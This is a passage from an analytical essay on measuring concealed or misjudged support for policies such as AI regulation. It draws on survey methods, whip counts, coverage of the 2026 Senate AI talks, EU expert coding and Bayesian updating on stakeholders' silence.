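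The best data on misjudged support concern climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a 2021 survey in which 6,119 American adults guessed what percentage of the country supported each of four climate policies. The true figures came from Yale University polls that used the same survey company and the same policy descriptions. At least 66% of Americans supported each policy, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. The average guess was at least 20 points too low in every state and demographic group.

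People make the same error worldwide. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, respondents guessed that 43% of others in their country would be willing to do so. Our World in Data reports that people guessed too low in every country.

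Some of that gap may come from exaggerated support. According to the press release *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), interviewers questioned people by telephone or face to face, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that you would give 1% of your income. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*, which used list experiments in Germany and the US, raises a similar doubt about direct questions. If politeness accounted for 10 of the 69 points, the gap would shrink from 26 points to 16.

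People are also bad at guessing percentages of any kind, which is a more serious problem. In five experiments with 5,081 people, Tiede and colleagues' *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that participants underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that in one experiment, 37% said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when given the chance. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier studies.

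| Opinion or action | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Support for renewable energy on US public land | 80% | 43% |
| Willingness to give 1% of income, 125 countries | 69% | 43% |
| Support for a US carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support for a US "Green New Deal" | 66% | 38% |
| Willingness to donate to WWF | 37% | 34% |
| Actual donation to WWF | 4% | 23% |

The two WWF rows fit a rule in which the average guess equals 22% plus a third of the true share. The rule predicts an average guess of 45% for the global survey, where people guessed 43%, and 44% for the carbon tax, where they guessed 37%. This comparison is rough because it mixes countries and questions, but it suggests that ordinary bad guessing could account for about three-quarters of the carbon tax gap. The rest may arise, for example, because people have an outdated picture of public opinion or assume that others think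 as they do. Republicans, who support these policies less, guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats.

If guesses drift towards the middle, researchers who ask only about popular policies will find that people underestimate support. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, found that Americans underestimated support for 20 such initiatives by 28 to 46 points. But the researchers had picked the 20 most popular from a list of 50. Their scale also had no neutral option, and they counted people who "somewhat" supported an initiative as supporters. People guessing the total may not have been thinking of such mild approval.

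The gap can almost disappear when people aren't asked for a percentage. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* reports a survey in which 7,191 people rated the EU's climate goals on a five-point scale and then rated what they believed others thought of them. For the less ambitious goals, 70% were in favour and 70% believed that others were.

### What congressional staff think voters want

A legislator's position depends partly on what the legislator believes voters want, and much of that belief comes from staff. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions, including on familiar issues such as the minimum wage and the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, according to a summary of the study. Sparkman and colleagues note that many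 staff also underestimated local support for restrictions on carbon pollution.

Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups had a more distorted picture. This could matter for AI, since companies and their trade groups do most of the lobbying on it. But those companies disagree about audits and pre-emption, so their lobbyists may not all push an office's estimate in the same direction.

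Staff are therefore unreliable sources on what a district wants, but their beliefs can still help predict what a member will do. If 65% of a district supports an audit law and the member's office thinks only 35% do, the member may avoid the bill even if she privately likes it. Showing her a good local poll might win her vote without changing her opinion of audits.

Researchers have used a similar method to change elected officials' stated views on another subject. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) describes a survey experiment with 534 state legislators. Those who received accurate information about the other party became less willing to endorse undemocratic practices themselves. The experiment measured only their survey answers, not how they later voted.

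### When correcting the mistake changes behaviour

The strongest evidence that misjudging others' views can keep people from acting on their own comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically have the final word on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men, even their own neighbours, agreed.

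The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of men the true level of support. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though signing up had a cost. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. Because the men were chosen at random, these differences are good evidence that the information changed behavior.

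Tiede's team got a weaker result. Participants who learned that 68% of others were willing to donate to WWF said they were more willing to donate themselves, but they did not donate more. The stakes may explain the difference. A Saudi man may worry what his neighbours will think if his wife takes a job, so learning that they approve removes an obstacle. But online donations are private, and donors still have to pay. Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University, who was not involved in the research, told Milligan that visible behaviour such as protesting might influence others more than private donations do.

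By that reasoning, correcting a misperception should affect an open letter more than an anonymous survey. A supporter who has stayed quiet because she expects colleagues to disapprove may sign once she learns that 40% of them agree with her. If she fears her manager instead, the same news gives her little protection.

A company or union could test whether underestimating support keeps people from signing a petition. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 40% of staff support the petition, but their average guess is 20%. The company or union could announce the true figure in half of the offices, chosen at random, and count signatures in all of them. If 8% sign in the informed offices and 4% in the others, the misjudgement was keeping some supporters silent. If the shares are equal, either the staff had other reasons not to sign or the news had spread between offices.

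### Nobody seems to have measured it for AI

No published study appears to have compared actual and perceived support for AI regulation or an AI slowdown, so pluralistic ignorance on these questions is plausible but unproven. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Those figures describe people's own views, not what they think others want. Law and colleagues mention AI as a danger to future generations, but none of their 20 initiatives concerns it.

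The climate results shouldn't be used to fill the gap, because even closely related questions can produce different errors. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students in Riyadh who were asked the Saudi question also underestimated support for women's work, but that questions about its effect on families produced markedly different patterns.

The rule from the WWF figures gives a rough benchmark for a future survey. If people guess about AI as they did about donations, we should expect average guesses of about 44% for the share wanting more regulation and about 26% for the share wanting less. We would learn little about AI in particular from such guesses. An average guess of 25% for more regulation would be more interesting, because people's general tendency to guess badly would not fully explain it. A survey inside an AI company should therefore include both popular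 and unpopular measures. If staff underestimate support for audits but overestimate support for a permanent ban by a similar amount, they are probably just unsure.

### Asking about colleagues

Employees who won't reveal their own view may still describe the views of the people around them. A researcher can ask them a social-circle question, such as what percentage of the colleagues they talk to every month support an audit rule, and average the answers. Each respondent also supplies some information about people who never opened the survey.

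The psychologist Mirta Galesic and her colleagues reported in 2018 that asking people how their social contacts would vote had predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than asking people about their own intentions. But voters often discuss elections openly with friends, so the method may work less well for an opinion that people hide at work.

An invented example shows how it can help. A company has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 support the rule. Supporters are nervous, so only 10% of them answer the survey, compared with 20% of everyone else. That gives 40 supporters among 160 respondents, so asking them directly would give an estimate of 25% support, when the true figure is 40%.

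Suppose everyone has the same number of contacts, and that people mix mostly with those who agree with them. Supporters make up 60% of a supporter's contacts but only about 27% of anyone else's. If respondents describe their contacts accurately, the average answer is

(40 × 60% + 120 × 26.7%) / 160 = 35%.

The social-circle question has removed two-thirds of the error, but it can't remove the rest because the respondents are disproportionately non-supporters and so are their friends. With a random sample of all 1,000 staff, the average would be exactly 40%, however much friends resembled each other. The uneven response also wouldn't bias the average if everyone's contacts were a perfect cross-section of the company.

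### Counting supporters among 5,000 colleagues

The network scale-up method asks for numbers instead of percentages. Researchers use it to estimate the size of groups that are hard to survey directly. Suppose 250 employees each know 20 colleagues, 5,000 in total, and together count 1,750 supporters of the audit rule. The estimated support rate is

1,750 / 5,000 = 35%.

If respondents in a company of 1,000 people give 5,000 reports about their colleagues, they have counted each employee five times on average, so the reports cover at most 1,000 people. Respondents also count well-connected staff more often. If safety researchers know more colleagues than accountants do, and support the rule more, the estimate of support will be too high.

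Concealment is a bigger problem, because people who hide their views from a pollster often hide them from colleagues too. Let *v* be the share of supporters whom their colleagues recognise as supporters, and *f* the share of everyone else whom colleagues mistake for supporters. The counted share is then *πv* + (1 − *π*)*f*, where *π* is the true support rate, and so

*π* = (0.35 − *f*) / (*v* − *f*).

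If colleagues recognise 70% of supporters and make no false identifications, a reported rate of 35% implies a true rate of 50%. If they also mistake 10% of non-supporters for supporters, the true rate is about 42%. Both cases produce the same count of 1,750, just as the same petition total can result from many different signing probabilities.

The researcher can estimate *v* by asking supporters in an anonymous survey how many of their colleagues know their view. The estimate will probably be too high, because people who are open with colleagues are also more likely to take part. It can still serve as an upper limit on *v*, which helps to set a lower limit on support.

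The questionnaire should also let people say they don't know. A respondent who must sort all 20 colleagues into supporters and opponents will guess about the quiet ones, perhaps from their jobs or her own opinion. Suppose the 250 respondents instead report 1,750 supporters, 1,250 opponents and 2,000 colleagues whose views they don't know. If they classified the others correctly, support among all the colleagues counted is between 35% and 75%. This range is wide, but reporting only the 35% would treat all 2,000 unknowns as non-supporters.

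Respondents need to report how many colleagues hold each view, without naming them. In a team of four, even that number can reveal who holds an unwelcome opinion, so the researcher should combine the results from small teams before showing them to anyone.

### Rewarding sincere answers

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Under his method, the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. Answers earn more if they turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The score for giving an answer is

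log(*x* / *y*),

where *x* is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y* is their average prediction of that share. (Prelec uses a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.) A second score rewards accurate predictions.

If 35% of respondents support an audit rule and the average prediction was 25%, each supporter scores log(0.35/0.25), or about 0.34. The other 65% were predicted, on average, to make up 75% of respondents, so each of them scores about −0.14. The researcher converts the scores into payments.

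Respondents must answer before they know which opinion is surprisingly common, so they can't simply claim that one for the reward. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Consistent with this, Law and colleagues found that people with exceptional concern for future generations estimated others' support at 52% on average, compared with 39% for everyone else.

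Suppose supporters of the audit rule expect 40% of respondents to support it, while non-supporters expect 20%. A supporter who knows about this difference expects the average prediction to be about 28%, because she thinks 60% of respondents are non-supporters, who will predict 20%. She therefore expects support to be more common than predicted, and expects to earn most by admitting that she supports the rule. A non-supporter who knows about the difference expects 20% support and an average prediction of about 24%. Since he expects support to be less common than predicted, he expects to earn most by saying that he doesn't support the rule.

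The proof requires many respondents who reason in roughly this way and expect others to answer honestly. Few employees will work through logarithms, so a researcher has to tell them that truthful answers earn more and hope they believe it. A payment of £20 may persuade someone who would otherwise answer carelessly, but it won't persuade someone who thinks she could lose her job over the answer.

The scores also can't make a sample representative. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees take part and all of them answer sincerely, the researcher still learns nothing about the other 800. The researcher could add social-circle questions, which gather some information about those who didn't take part.

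### When respondents repeat the news

People may base their answers to second-order questions on headlines instead of what they know about others. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, an employee could have read that AI researchers were terrified and raised her estimate of her colleagues' support for a slowdown, even if none of them had mentioned it. A hundred employees who had read the same article would give similar answers, and their agreement would look like strong evidence.

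The climate results give this objection some support. Sparkman and colleagues found that people's guesses about their own state were about as inaccurate as their guesses about the whole country, which suggests they drew on a general impression rather than local knowledge. Followers of conservative news outlets made larger errors than others. But people may choose outlets that suit their existing opinions, and the audiences of every type of outlet guessed about 25 to 30 points too low. News consumption may therefore explain some of the differences between people better than it explains the error they share.

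A researcher can compare teams to check whether employees' estimates reflect more than what they read in the news. Suppose staff in one team estimate that about 60% of their colleagues support the measure, and staff in another estimate about 20%. If the teams' anonymous answers about their own views differ in the same direction, the respondents probably know something about the people they work with. If every team estimates 45%, they may all be repeating the same story.

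It also helps to ask how many colleagues each respondent has discussed the measure with. Someone who has talked to eight people about audits has better evidence of colleagues' views than someone who has talked to none. But those eight may be unusually interested in the subject, so the researcher should report estimates from both kinds of respondent.

Researchers can also check respondents' estimates against public facts. The Pacing the Frontier petition lists most of its signers by name, so a researcher can ask employees what share of their colleagues signed openly and compare the answers with the list. If 7% of a company's staff signed by name and respondents put the figure at 20%, they are probably also overestimating less visible kinds of support. Asking the same questions before and after a major news story would help too, particularly if they include a measure that the story didn't mention.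 If estimates suddenly rise only for the measure in the news, respondents may be reacting to the coverage, but their colleagues may also have started to speak more openly about it. Asking respondents whether anyone had told them something new that week would help to distinguish these explanations.

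## Insider counts and expert-coded positions

In the US Congress, each party appoints whips, members who ask colleagues how they intend to vote and try to win over those who disagree. They keep a private tally of the answers, called a whip count.

### How a whip count works

Party leaders choose a question about a bill, such as "Will you vote for the audit clause?", and each whip puts it to an assigned group of members. The whips report the answers to the leaders, who use the total to decide whether to hold a vote and whom to try to persuade first. They may repeat the count as the vote approaches, or give up. In early 2017 House Republican leaders repeatedly counted votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act without bringing the repeal to the floor.

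A member of Congress has less reason to mislead a party whip than to mislead the public. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Unbundling Polarization*, used whip counts to separate what members wanted from what their parties made them do. They argue that members deal with their whips too often to get away with systematic lying, and that whips know their colleagues' districts well enough to notice it. Party leaders also wouldn't spend time on uninformative counts.

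These are good reasons to trust a count more than a floor vote, but members' answers still aren't secret from their party's leaders. *Role of the Whip*, from the House Majority Whip's office, describes the job as "mobilizing the party vote on important legislation", so the whip who asks members how they will vote also presses them to support the party. A member who expects to give in eventually may say yes at once. Another who intends to vote yes may claim to be undecided, hoping that the leaders will offer something for the vote.

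The economists' model rules out the second tactic by assuming that the whip learns each member's true position before applying any pressure. It also assumes the party is so large that one member's answer cannot affect what the leaders do. In a real House, a few votes can decide a bill, so a member who holds out may well gain by it.

### What happened between the count and the vote

Parties keep their counts private, so researchers usually find them years later in the papers of retired leaders. An archive project described on the grants website Grantome includes records of more than 600 counts taken since the Second World War. Researchers can see who changed sides by matching a count with the later vote on the same bill.

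*Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Burden and Frisby, 2004) compares Democratic whip counts with members' later votes on 16 bills in the House of 1971–72. Two-thirds of the members who switched between the count and the vote moved towards the leaders' position.

A net gain for party leaders between the whip count and the vote is stronger evidence of pressure than it may seem, because random changes of mind usually hurt the side that starts with more support. Suppose 200 members say at the count that they will support the leaders and 50 say they won't, and a tenth of each group later changes its mind for reasons unconnected with the leaders. The leaders would lose 20 supporters and gain only five. Burden and Frisby argue that their comparison understates the leaders' influence because it misses members who had already given in when the whip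 first asked.

A 2018 working paper by Canen and colleagues covers many more bills, 340 in all, with whip counts from 1977 to 1986. Democrats counted 270 of them and Republicans 70. On majority-party bills that had both a count and a vote, they found that about 160 members sided with the leaders at the count and 218 at the vote. A House majority is 218, so the leaders seem to have found about as many extra votes as they needed. An analyst with only the roll calls would have overestimated sincere support by more than a third.

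Some of the 58 extra votes may not have come from pressure. Some members may have been undecided at the count, and the leaders may have amended a bill to satisfy others. The figure of 160 also does not equal private support, since it probably includes some members who had given in early and leaves out some who were holding out for a favour.

To estimate how much of the change came from the party, the economists give each member a fixed ideology *θ* and each bill a dividing point *c*. In a simplified version, the chance that a member says yes at the count is

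Φ(*c* − *θ*),

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. At the vote it becomes

Φ((*c* − *θ* + *y*) / √2),

where *y* is the pressure that the party can apply. The division by √2 allows for unpredictable events between the count and the vote, which make ideology a weaker guide to behaviour.

Of 100 members whose ideology puts them 0.5 on the opposing side of a bill, about 31 would say yes at the count. At the vote, 36 would say yes without any party pressure, and 64 would if *y* is 1. Party pressure therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 yes votes gained between the count and the vote.

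The calculation needs many bills. If an AI company disclosed a serious accident between the count and the vote on an audit bill, dozens of members might switch because of the news, and their switches would look the same as switches caused by pressure. Over hundreds of bills, such events should help the leaders about as often as they hurt them.

Canen and colleagues attribute about 40% of the gap between the parties' voting records in 1977–86 to party discipline and the rest to ideology. That puts the typical Democrat and Republican only about 60% as far apart as standard roll-call estimates suggest. In their model, the Reagan tax cuts of 1981 and 1984 and the Social Security Amendments of 1983 were among the bills that would have failed or lost substantial support without party control. *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization* (2020), by the same economists, puts discipline's share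 at around 65% in 2018.

Party discipline affects how well past votes predict members' positions on an AI bill. If discipline explains most of the gap between the parties' voting records, more members hold moderate views than their votes suggest. In that case, some will vote against an audit rule they would accept if their party left them free to choose, and others will vote for it only because their leaders insist.

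Archived counts can also show where members stood on bills that never reached the floor. Of the 340 counted bills, 102 have no matching vote, so the count may be the only record of members' positions. That record is partial because each party usually asks only its own members. For example, a Democratic count of 150 in favour and 100 against doesn't show whether 68 Republicans would have joined the supporters to make a majority.

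Leaders also count support for only some bills. Canen and colleagues estimate that of every 100 issues the majority party could take up, it sends 86 straight to a vote, drops seven without counting, and counts seven, of which it abandons two. These figures depend on assumptions about proposals that nobody saw, but they suggest that leaders count unusual bills, which they expect to be difficult but not hopeless. Average support for the counted bills would therefore be a poor guide to support for a routine bill.

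### The Senate talks of September 2026

Counts for a current bill are still secret, so outsiders must rely on what insiders tell reporters. The US Senate's talks on AI safety show how this can mislead. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the November election and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill by then.

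The first report relied on unnamed people familiar with negotiations between Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published the next day, cited Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the talks.

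Outsiders don't know why these people spoke, but the people with the best information about support often have the most to gain from exaggerating it. An aide to a negotiating senator may want undecided senators to think that a deal is coming and that they should join before it closes, or may want to see how companies react to a clause before the senator commits to it. A lobbyist might try to alarm other companies into opposition by revealing a clause that would let the government block a model's release. Whips have similar motives because their duties, as Evans lists them in *Growing the vote*, include speaking publicly for the party.

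Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on X before the optimistic report appeared. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* reported the 9 September post two days later. An analyst who gave the anonymous account more weight because it was exclusive would have ignored better evidence that was public.

Motives can also shape what people say on the record. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy said on 16 September that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible". He was right about the timing, but he was also promoting his own "kill switch" bill that day as the only practical option, and the failure of the larger talks would have strengthened his case.

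Cruz and Klobuchar's admission on 29 September that the talks had stalled is more credible, because both had put their names to the talks and stood to lose something by making it. Their explanation for the stall deserves less trust. Cruz said that he wanted to move forward and was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement, which implies that somebody else was in the way. A headline carried by Newsquawk cited sources who told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. That is a third-hand claim by unnamed people, and anyone in the talks who wanted to avoid blame would have had a reason to make it.

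Even accurate leaks would not have revealed the support rate in the Senate, because they concerned whether three senators could agree on a text, and nobody had yet asked the other 97 to support one. The proposal was also changing. Reuters' sources said on 11 September that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have to block a model. Four days later Reuters described another option, letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. A senator might have backed one version and rejected the other.

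Several news stories can also come from one conversation. LaCasse was passing on Semafor's report, and the aide and lobbyist in Reuters' second story may have been the same people as in its first. Someone who counted articles would have seen growing confirmation, even though there may have been only a handful of sources.

Like a claim of hidden support, a leak deserves more weight if it gives a number that could turn out to be wrong, such as "54 senators told us on Tuesday that they would vote for this text". A leak also deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest. A sponsor's aide who admits to having only 45 votes is probably not trying to create enthusiasm.

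All such information goes out of date quickly. The November election gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the next Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship. He told the Associated Press, in a report WFTV carried as *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, that he still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. That shows support for addressing the subject rather than for a specific proposal, and an analyst would have to start again with whatever text the new majority proposes.

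### Asking every insider the same questions

Researchers can get more information from insiders by asking them all the same questions and recording the answers as numbers, a method political scientists call expert coding. Its best-known use in legislative politics is the Decision-Making in the European Union project, which studies how the EU's member governments settle disagreements over proposed laws.

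The project's researchers interviewed specialists who had followed a proposal closely, such as officials and diplomats. For each disputed issue, the specialists described the most extreme outcomes that anyone wanted, which became 0 and 100 on a scale. They then placed every government on that scale and rated the issue's salience, meaning how much each government cared about it.

The scale is valuable because researchers can learn little about governments' positions from votes in the Council, where national ministers decide on EU laws. Ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone can accept the text, and they rarely record dissent. During negotiations on the EU AI Act in November 2023, for example, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built, should follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions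 at first. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed a final text with binding duties for those developers. A researcher who saw only the February decision would conclude that every government wanted the Act.

Suppose 0 on the scale means codes of conduct alone and 100 means strict legal duties for every foundation model. Specialists interviewed in November 2023 would probably have placed the three governments near 0. The third round of the project's data ends in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the Act, so it includes no positions on the Act. Press reports and leaked papers could supply some of these positions, but mostly for the large countries that attracted attention.

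A specialist can be wrong, so the project compared placements with Council documents and with the answers of other specialists. But the documents record what governments asked for in writing, which may be a bargaining position, and two specialists may agree because they heard the same rumour. If three specialists each tend to be wrong by 15 points, for unrelated reasons, their average will tend to be wrong by about 9. If all three relied on the same diplomat, averaging their answers won't reduce the error.

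A specialist who already knows the outcome may remember the winners as more determined than they were. For an AI bill still under negotiation, it would therefore be best to collect placements before the decision, from people on both sides. If a campaigner for the bill and a lobbyist against it independently put a senator at 60, that is more convincing than five campaigners doing so.

### From positions to a forecast

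The simplest way to turn such placements into a forecast is the **compromise model**. It assumes that the outcome will be an average of everyone's positions, in which an actor counts for more if it has more power and cares more:

forecast = Σ(*power* × *salience* × *position*) / Σ(*power* × *salience*).

The table works through an invented dispute over how strict an audit rule should be, where 100 is the strictest.

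| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 36 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6.5 | 266 |

The forecast is 266 / 6.5 = 40.9. This is lower than the plain average of the positions, which is 50, because the opponents of a strict rule have more power than its supporters and care more. Weighting the positions by power alone would give 45, and by salience alone 48.

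Salience is hard to judge from outside, and a mistake about one actor can shift the forecast. If E's salience is really 0.3, its weight falls to 0.6 and the forecast rises to 48.4. If specialists disagree about E's salience, the analyst should report a range of roughly 41 to 48.

Other forecasting rules are more sensitive to this kind of correction. One uses the weighted median, the position at which half of the total weight lies on each side. Correcting E's salience to 0.3 moves the weighted median 30 points, from D's position at 20 to C's position at 50, while the average moves by 7.5 points.

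The average has a different weakness, because an actor can pull it in its favor by exaggerating. If D wants 20 but claims to want 0, and the specialists believe it, the forecast drops from 40.9 to 35.4. Negotiators know that their opening demands affect the compromise, so specialists need to say whether they are recording what an actor demands or what it would privately choose.

A forecast of 40.9 predicts how strict the rule will be, not the rate of support for it. To find out who supports a particular text, an analyst has to compare it with the alternative. Suppose the proposed rule is at 60 on the scale and the alternative is no rule, at 0. An actor that prefers whichever option is closer to its own position will support the rule if that position is above 30. A, B and C do, which is three of the five actors and 6 of the 10 units of power. If the alternative is instead a compromise text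 at 41, only actors above 50.5 prefer the stricter rule, so support falls to A and B even though no actor has changed its position.

This makes coded positions more flexible than a list of endorsements. Once specialists have placed the actors on a scale, an analyst can estimate support for several versions of a bill without interviewing anyone again, as long as the versions differ on the issue the scale measures. The FRONTIER Act would need at least two scales, one for audits and one for pre-emption, because a company can want both a strict federal audit and a federal override of every state law.

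*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, tested the compromise model against more complex models. Some of these simulated governments trading concessions across issues, while others predicted outcomes from the EU's formal voting rules. The compromise model, a simple weighted average, did about as well as the best bargaining models and generally better than those built on formal rules. One likely reason is that EU governments try to satisfy nearly everyone instead of stopping at the smallest majority the rules require. An averaging model may work less well for the US House, where a party with 218 votes can ignore the other side.

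### Bueno de Mesquita's model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a more ambitious model from the same three inputs of position, power and salience. His computer program simulates rounds of bargaining in which each actor calculates whether it could gain by challenging another actor to move closer to its own position. Actors that expect to lose a confrontation make concessions, and the rounds continue until more would achieve little.

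The model's promoters often claim it is right about 90% of the time, a figure from an evaluation by the CIA, which used the method for political forecasts. Critics object that outsiders could not easily check this. Many of the forecasts Bueno de Mesquita sold were confidential, and his published descriptions left other researchers unsure exactly how the program worked. He has replied that he set out the model in academic publications and released a number of forecasts in print before the events took place.

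Published forecasts are a good answer to the charge that he explained events only afterwards, but they are weaker evidence of overall accuracy because readers can't compare them with the confidential ones. If a forecaster makes 200 predictions and publishes 20, those 20 show how well the method does in general only if nobody chose them for being easy.

A success rate also means little without a comparison. If 90 of 100 AI bills die in committee, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about who supports the bills. A model that is right about 92 of the 100 improves on that only slightly. Predicting which ten bills survive, or how strict each resulting law will be, would be more impressive.

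The more elaborate model also needs to beat the simple average when both use the same inputs. If specialists supply accurate positions, almost any sensible formula may do well, mostly because of the specialists' work. An analyst studying the next federal AI bill could test this by publishing every placement and rating before the vote, along with both methods' forecasts. Others could then rerun the calculations, replace a rating they think is wrong and see whether the forecast changes.

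## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An analyst can combine signatures, votes, lobbying records and surveys by giving each member of a group a probability of supporting the measure and revising it as evidence comes in. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the wording of the measure, the alternative to it, and the group.
2. List every member of the group, including those who have said nothing.
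3. Record each signal that a member has sent, with its date and what it cost the sender.
4. Give each member a starting probability based on how similar people acted in similar cases.
5. Update that probability for each signal, including silence.
6. Add up the probabilities to get the expected number of supporters, and work out how far off that number could be.
7. Save the estimate with its date, and score it once the answer is known.

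The date of a signal matters because both the number of supporters and the measure's text can change. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors at introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Crowell & Moring counted 11 on 18 November. The next day Trahan published her outline of a revised version, so only her name among the 11 is evidence of support for that version.

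### Choosing similar cases

Choosing a starting probability involves a lot of judgement. In 2024, while California's SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, someone started an online forum discussion titled *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* and put the usual veto rate at about 15%. Others replied that this bill was unusually controversial, because several Democrats had voted against it and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had denounced it. One of them estimated an 80% chance of a veto.

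Newsom did veto the bill. He also signed 17 other AI bills, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, so an analyst who started from his record on AI bills would have been misled as badly as one who started from his record on all bills.

Bills that both large technology companies and national party leaders opposed would have been a better comparison, but few exist. If a governor had vetoed three of five such bills, the underlying veto rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. An analyst therefore has to choose between many cases that fit poorly and a few that fit well, and should check whether the final estimate depends on that choice.

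### What one stakeholder's silence is worth

Suppose a company has said nothing about an audit bill, and similar companies have supported similar bills 40% of the time. From those earlier bills, the analyst estimates that half of supporters and 80% of opponents stay silent at this stage.

Of 100 such companies, 40 would be supporters, and 20 of those would be silent. The other 60 would be opponents, and 48 of those would be silent. That makes 68 silent companies, of which 20 are supporters, so the company's silence lowers its probability of support from 40% to 29%. In general, if *π* is the starting probability, *s*₁ the share of supporters who stay silent and *s*₀ the share of opponents who do, the new probability is

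*π* × *s*₁ / (*π* × *s*₁ + (1 − *π*) × *s*₀).

If the two rates were reversed, 80% of supporters and half of opponents would stay silent. That pattern would be plausible among employees whose manager opposes the bill. Of 100 people, 32 supporters and 30 opponents would be silent, so silence would raise the probability of support to 52%.

If the analyst has no idea which pattern applies, one stakeholder's silence leaves the probability of support at 40%. But among many silent stakeholders, the true share of supporters would be about 29% or 52%, and probably not 40%. A wrong assumption about why people are silent affects the estimate for every silent stakeholder, so adding more stakeholders doesn't average out the error.

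The analyst can update on other signals in the same way. A signal that is easy to send barely changes the estimate, because opponents send it too. If 90% of supporters and 70% of opponents in a legislature would post something in praise of AI safety, such a post raises the probability that a legislator supports the measure from 40% to 46%. Signing a discharge petition against her own party's leaders is far riskier. If 30% of supporters and 3% of opponents would do it, her signature alone raises the probability from 40% to 87%.

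An analyst must also avoid counting one signal several times. If the legislator repeats the post in a newsletter and a local paper quotes it, treating the post, the newsletter and the quote as separate signals would raise her probability to 59%, although she has revealed nothing new.

### Selection models

In a large group, researchers can try to estimate from data how silence depends on opinion. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s. It is often used to estimate what wages people could earn when only those with jobs report a wage, and people with poor prospects may be less likely to take a job. Berinsky's correction of the school-integration poll used a related model.

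A selection model has two equations. A stakeholder speaks if

*γz* + *u* > 0,

and supports the measure if

*βx* + *e* > 0.

Here *z* stands for known traits that affect speaking, such as an organisation's size, and *x* for known traits that affect preference, such as its industry. *u* and *e* stand for everything the researcher hasn't measured. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, silence is ignorable once the model accounts for the known traits. If they are positively correlated, as they were in Berinsky's poll, the model lowers its estimate for the silent organisations.

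To estimate that correlation reliably, the researcher needs something that affects whether stakeholders speak but not what they want. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For example, the researcher could ask 200 organisations for their position on a bill and send a reminder to 100 of them, chosen at random. The reminder should make an organisation more likely to answer without changing its opinion.

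Of the 100 organisations that get no reminder, 30 answer, and 21 of those (70%) favour the bill. Of the 100 that get a reminder, 60 answer, and 36 of those (60%) favour it. The reminder therefore brings in about 30 extra answers, of which only 15 (50%) are favourable, so organisations that need more prompting like the bill less. If support keeps falling at the same rate among the 40 that don't answer even after a reminder, about 27% of them are in favour, and true support is about 47%, well below the 60% or 70% found by counting replies.

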